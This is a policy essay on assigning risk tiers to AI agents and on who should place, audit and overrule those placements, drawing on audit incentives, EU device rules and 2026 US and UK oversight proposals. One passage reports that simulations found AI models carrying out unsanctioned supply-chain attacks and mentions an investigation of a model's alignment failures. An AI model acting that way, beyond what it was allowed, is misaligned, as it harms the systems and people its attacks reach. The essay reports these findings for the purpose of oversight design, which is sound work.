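An agent should get a new tier assignment before its reach widens, whether through a new tool, credential or network route, a higher transaction limit, or a new source of outside text. It should also get one before a safeguard is removed, including when it switches from proposing commands to executing them. Growth in copies or customers needs a threshold set in advance, such as a doubling, because no single day's increase looks important.

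Changing an agent's model makes the old test results unreliable, though it leaves the worst loss much the same unless the new model is skilled enough to extend its own reach. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more such attacks from GPT-6 Astra than from its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. But in the recreated incident, Opus 5.5 attacked less than earlier Anthropic models. Since an owner can't predict whether a new model will attack more or less, the deployment should move to the "no tested check" column until the company has repeated its tests. The same should apply when the main prompt is rewritten.

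Some reassessments should happen even when the owner has changed nothing. UK AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Scheduled reviews, perhaps every six months, would catch such slow changes. An incident elsewhere with the same model should also prompt a review, because AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) presents its findings about Mythos 5 as relevant well beyond AISI's own tests.

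Reassessing an agent after each change would be workable because most updates would require only a repeat of the automated tests, not weeks of work. The company could skip even those tests for changes that only remove permissions. A company that can't repeat its tests as often as its supplier changes the model can ask the supplier for a fixed version, or accept the higher tier until it has repeated them.

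## Who should place the agent, check it and overrule

Even a good lookup table gives the wrong tier if the owner of an agent understates the worst loss or claims a safeguard that nobody has tested. Somebody has to write the table, place each agent in it, examine the evidence, and overrule the others when they are wrong. Seven kinds of organisation could do at least part of this work:

| Candidate | What it knows | What it gains from a low tier | What it can do at scale |
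|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the agent behaved in tests, but not what each customer connects to it | Lower costs and faster sales | Assess all its own products |
| Deployer | The agent's accounts, limits and supervisors | Less work and an earlier start | Assess all its own agents |
| Buyer | What it needs the agent for | Perhaps a lower price, but more risk | Little alone, though a group of buyers can set common requirements |
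| Paid auditor | What the client shows it, plus experience from other clients | A satisfied client who comes back | As many audits as it has trained staff |
| Insurer | Claims from many companies | More policies, but also more claims | Price thousands of agents, mostly from forms |
| Standards body | The usual hazards in an industry | Depends on which companies write its standards | Write rules for every agent, but place none of them |
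| Regulator | What companies must report, and incidents across the market | A smaller workload | Check a sample and compel companies to answer |

The developer and the deployer know the most about an agent, but they also save the most if it is placed in a low tier. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) sorts hundreds of ways to assess AI by scope and independence, and finds a similar tradeoff between access and credibility in each.

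The bank with the refund agent is both a buyer and a deployer, and its interests change when it signs the contract. While choosing a product, it wants the vendor to go through every possible test. Once the agent is running, a higher tier means more work for the bank itself.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, argues that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but cannot replace them. That is right, because outside assessors will not know a system as well as the people who built it. But that knowledge isn't enough reason to let the builders make the final decision on the system's tier.

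### Why self-classification drifts down

Self-classification would drift towards low tiers even if every company were honest. Suppose 100 companies place their own agents, and by mistake ten choose a tier that is too high and ten choose one that is too low. The ten that chose too high a tier have to pay for scrutiny they don't need, so they look for the mistake and correct it. The other ten save money and have no reason to look. After a while, nearly all the remaining mistakes are agents placed too low.

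Some companies will also misdeclare on purpose, and the earlier cases suggest how. A company can:

- leave the dangerous part out of the scope, as vendors could under the Common Criteria
- split a system into harmless-looking modules, which the European Commission expects some providers to try
- add a human decision that changes little, as New York's rule on hiring software allows
- write a harmless purpose in the manual, like the software company that excludes hiring from its office agent's uses

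Misdeclaring pays when the cost it saves, *S*, is greater than the chance of detection, *p*, times the penalty, *F*:

*S* > *p* × *F*.

Suppose the higher tier requires an outside audit for $1 million, roughly the starting price of an AAL-2 audit, while the lower tier requires only a self-assessment for $50,000. A company that falsely claims the lower tier saves $950,000. If the chance of detection is 5%, a penalty deters the company only if it exceeds

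$950,000 ÷ 0.05 = $19 million.

If the company also has to pay for the audit it skipped, the figure falls slightly, to about $18 million.

Under the EU's AI Act, only a company with a worldwide turnover above roughly €630 million could be fined €19 million for misclassifying a system. A medium-sized company with a turnover of €20 million would pay at most 3% of that, or €600,000. If it saved €950,000 by misdeclaring, it would still profit even if it were certain to be fined. An authority can also take the system off the market, which may deter the company more than the fine.

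Real companies don't decide by this formula alone. They also care about their reputation, and many follow a rule simply because it is the law. But a company that follows the rule then has to compete with one that saved $950,000 by breaking it.

### Writing the table and placing the agent

Engineers in a standards body are well suited to the technical part of writing a table, such as deciding which tests can establish that a refund limit holds, and insurers can tell them which failures lead to claims. But a public authority should decide how much harm an agent could do to strangers before it needs an outside examination, because it answers to the people who would bear the harm. It should set these limits in money or numbers of people. Process companies that set their own limits for fatal accidents mostly chose figures within a tenfold range, so people near two similar plants could get different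 protection.

Developers should not write this part of the table, however well they know their models. OpenAI, for example, began rewriting its safety framework just as one of its models approached the top threshold. The rewrite may have improved the framework, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a new threshold is better or just more convenient for the developer.

The deployer should propose an agent's tier, because a tier applies to a deployment and the deployer is the only candidate that can see all of it. The bank knows which accounts its refund agent can use, what the limit is and who would notice a mistake. The vendor should supply the test results that the proposal relies on and be liable if they are false. If a regulator's staff placed every agent, they would still have to get these facts from the bank, and they might not notice what it left out.

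If the bank can't say what the agent's payment account permits, the agent should go in the high tier until the bank finds out.

### Who pays the examiner

An auditor who depends on a client for the next contract has a reason to go easy on that client. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this matters. Certain polluting factories there had to have regular environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories. About half of them kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives:

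- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other inspectors returned to a random selection of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Harvard Business School's summary says that audits under the old system were "80% more likely" to give falsely favorable results. This understates the difference, because an 80% fall means that false passes had been five times as common under the old system.

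Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. In response, the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread in the measurements.

This experiment is better evidence than anyone has about AI audits, because chance decided which factories got the new system. But the researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't establish which mattered most. Assigning auditors at random might achieve little if nobody repeats their measurements. The factories also faced a regulator that could punish them, so a truthful report had consequences.

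Some of the method would be even easier to apply to agents. An inspector has to travel to a factory to take a new sample of its smoke, but a second laboratory can rerun some of the adversarial tests on the same version of an agent from its own office. Rerunning the tests would not reveal that the first laboratory had never looked at the payment system, so the second laboratory would also have to compare the agent's actual permissions with the declared scope.

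Random assignment requires a supply of qualified auditors who can stand in for one another. That seems realistic for audits of refund agents, where much of the work is checking permissions and running standard tests. It is much harder for audits of the leading AI developers, because only a few hundred people in the world specialise in evaluating their models.

For refund agents, the banks could pay into a fund that a public authority runs. The authority would draw a laboratory at random for each agent and send a second one to repeat part of the work for every tenth agent. If a full examination cost $100,000 and a repeat cost $30,000, the repeats would add an average of

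0.1 × $30,000 = $3,000

per agent, or 3%. The EU has taken a step in this direction by letting the Commission choose the examiner for some AI systems, though the provider still pays the bill.

### A dispute rule that works before the sale

*Classification and Conformity Assessment* (2017), a chapter of the EU regulation on medical devices, divides products into classes I, IIa, IIb and III by their intended purpose and inherent risks. The manufacturer proposes a class. For most products above class I, an assessor called a notified body must then examine the product or the manufacturer's quality system before the product goes on sale. If the two disagree about the class, they must refer the dispute to the public authority in the manufacturer's country, which decides.

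Suppose a company sells software that recommends drug doses and classifies it as IIa. The notified body thinks a wrong dose could seriously harm a patient, which would put the software in class IIb. The dispute rule lets the notified body pass the decision to somebody who doesn't depend on the client's fees, before any patient has received a wrong dose. Otherwise, it would have to give in or risk losing the client.

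The rule has gaps. Most class I products never reach a notified body, so if a manufacturer wrongly puts its product in the lowest class, there may be nobody to dispute it. There is also no dispute if the manufacturer and the notified body agree on the wrong class. When a dispute does arise, the authority that decides it is in the manufacturer's own country and may feel some pressure to help a local company. The French digital tachograph passed its evaluation despite British and German doubts, which suggests that this danger is real.

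A version for agents should let more people start the procedure. An auditor, an insurer, a customer or one of the developer's own engineers could send evidence to the authority, which could also open a case itself. The agent would stay in the higher of the disputed tiers until the authority decided, which would give the developer a reason to supply evidence quickly.

Buyers, insurers and auditors can overrule a company only for their own purposes, by refusing to buy, refusing cover or withholding a certificate. None of them can stop an agent that harms people outside the contract, so a public authority needs the power to raise the tier of an agent already in use or suspend it. The authority also needs its own access to the evidence. Boeing's delegated certification work on the 737 MAX showed that legal power isn't enough without it.

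### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

American policy currently relies on the companies' own promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

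1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

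Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, one of the firms that audit agents for AIUC-1, so stricter qualifications could bring the firm business. The objection is still a good one. Desai describes an evaluator that helped design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report, and nothing in Desai's account of the accord would rule that out.

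The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so the companies being examined will write much of the table. The power to overrule stays inside each company too. An independent board committee that can overrule managers is worth having, but its members answer to the shareholders, not to the people an agent might harm.

Two signatories have since given outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

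These arrangements reduce the usual conflict between access and credibility, because outsiders see much of what insiders see. They are an improvement on a few weeks of testing through a programming interface. But they are voluntary, so a company that dislikes the findings can presumably let an agreement lapse. The agreements also don't give evaluators the power to stop the release of a model they judge too dangerous.

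### Licensed assessors in the draft American law

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives dated 2 June, contains the kind of rules the accord lacks. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license "independent verification organizations". To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding and submit its methods for approval. The Center would have to revoke the licence if, for example, the organisation's methods became obsolete or models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards.

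Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to hire a licensed organisation as an assessor within a year of the law's passage, and again every six months. They would have to give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The assessor would have to report any important limit on its scope or access, making it harder for a developer to hide a narrow audit behind a favourable conclusion. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the assessor would have seven days to tell the Center. A developer that refused to hire an assessor or give it access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A year of refusal could cost $365 million, compared with $19 million in the earlier example.

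The draft is weaker on what happens after an assessor finds a problem. The assessor recommends corrections, and the developer reports which actions it has taken, "if any". The draft leaves the rules for when a correction is mandatory to later regulations. The Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the section, but the section gives the Center no explicit power to block a model's release.

The developer would also choose its own assessor from the licensed ones. The Center could order another audit to reproduce the findings, which resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but these audits would not be random, and the draft doesn't require a different organisation to do them. Licensed assessors would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few organisations might accept the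 work without some protection, but this much would make the threat of losing the licence the main reason to be careful. The reports would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders could not check the assessors' reasoning the way they can check a Canadian department's answers.

The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that would require independent audits, was introduced in the House on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the broader draft. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls it a meaningful step but objects that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Without such records, an auditor has to reconstruct a decision from what people later say about it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached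 the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The June draft would do little about the bank's refund agent, even if Congress passed it unchanged. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the draft leaves most deployers outside its direct scope. The draft also concentrates on catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. That is a sensible priority for a law about frontier models, but somebody else would have to place and check most agents.

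### Britain's market and the risk of a bad one

Britain has concentrated on increasing the number of assessors, under a policy set by Keir Starmer's government, which has since left office. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that the country's AI assurance market has over 524 companies and contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. According to the roadmap, that contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Firms that assess other companies' systems are still a relatively small part of the market.

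More assessors would ease the staff shortage and make random assignment more practical. But a large market doesn't make assessors honest. Gujarat had enough auditors for its factories, and under the old system they reported what their clients wanted to hear. Britain should therefore decide who chooses and pays assessors before the market grows with clients doing both, as they usually do.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, sets out eight conditions for good outside assessment in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). It warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York's law on hiring software as an example of a law whose scope was too narrow to have much effect. The draft American law deserves the same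 scrutiny, since it would protect assessors from lawsuits without covering harms such as an agent's unfair rejection of job applicants.

### Objections to letting a regulator decide

Governments are slow, as the Orange Book evaluations showed, and a company may change its agent every week. If a regulator had to approve every placement in advance, useful agents would be delayed, or companies would start ignoring the rule.

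The regulator doesn't have to approve most placements in advance. The bank could file its proposed tier with its reasons and start using a low-tier or medium-tier agent the same day. The regulator would recheck a random selection later, and only high-tier agents would need an outside examination before launch. Suppose companies file 10,000 placements a year, each check takes five working days, and an examiner works 220 days a year:

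| What the regulator checks | Examiners needed | Chance of detecting a false placement | Penalty needed to deter a $950,000 saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every placement, before launch | 227 | 50% | $1.9 million |
| A random 40%, afterwards | 91 | 20% | $4.75 million |
| A random 10%, afterwards | 23 | 5% | $19 million |

The table assumes that an examiner recognises half of the false placements. A regulator with few staff therefore needs very large penalties. If it can't impose them, it needs more staff or better checks. The selection also has to include companies that claim an exemption, and New York's reviews did not include them.

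When placements are checked afterwards, a wrongly placed agent can do damage before anyone looks at it. To limit this, an agent with no filing, or an incomplete one, would count as high-tier by default, and using it without an examination would be a violation in itself. An inspector would only have to show that the filing was missing or incomplete, without proving how dangerous the agent was.

Regulators also tend to know less than the companies they supervise, as the FAA did with MCAS. Replacing them with private assessors would not entirely solve this. CDT's overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, whoever employs them. But much of the work of checking a placement is more routine. An examiner with IT auditing experience can, without understanding how the model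 works, find out whether an agent's account can pay out $500 or $5 million. For the difficult questions, the regulator can hire laboratories, as long as it keeps enough experts of its own to recognize a bad answer.

Politicians most readily object to the burden on small companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Franklin, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants to spare startups "unnecessary federal red tape". The bill's duties depend on the developer's size, which is reasonable for frontier models because training one takes a great deal of money. Size would be a poor basis for rules on agents, since a startup with three employees can sell an agent that reads and sends e-mail for thousands of companies.

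Desai makes a better version of the objection, warning that assurance too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. A startup with $500,000 in revenue can't easily pay $100,000 for an examination, but it can limit what its agent can do. If the agent drafts refunds but has no access to the payment system, the startup could show this with a list of permissions and a short test, and stay out of the high tier. A regulator could help by publishing free automated tests and basing contributions to the audit fund on revenue. A startup that still wants its agent to move large sums should have to pay for the examination, because customers lose the same amount whatever the size of the company that built the agent.

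Public records could show fraudsters exactly which refunds get no human review. To prevent this, the bank could publish the tier, the reasons for it, the kinds of accounts the agent can use and the date of the last test, but give the exact limits only to the regulator. Customers and researchers could still challenge a doubtful placement, and the regulator could check the limits.
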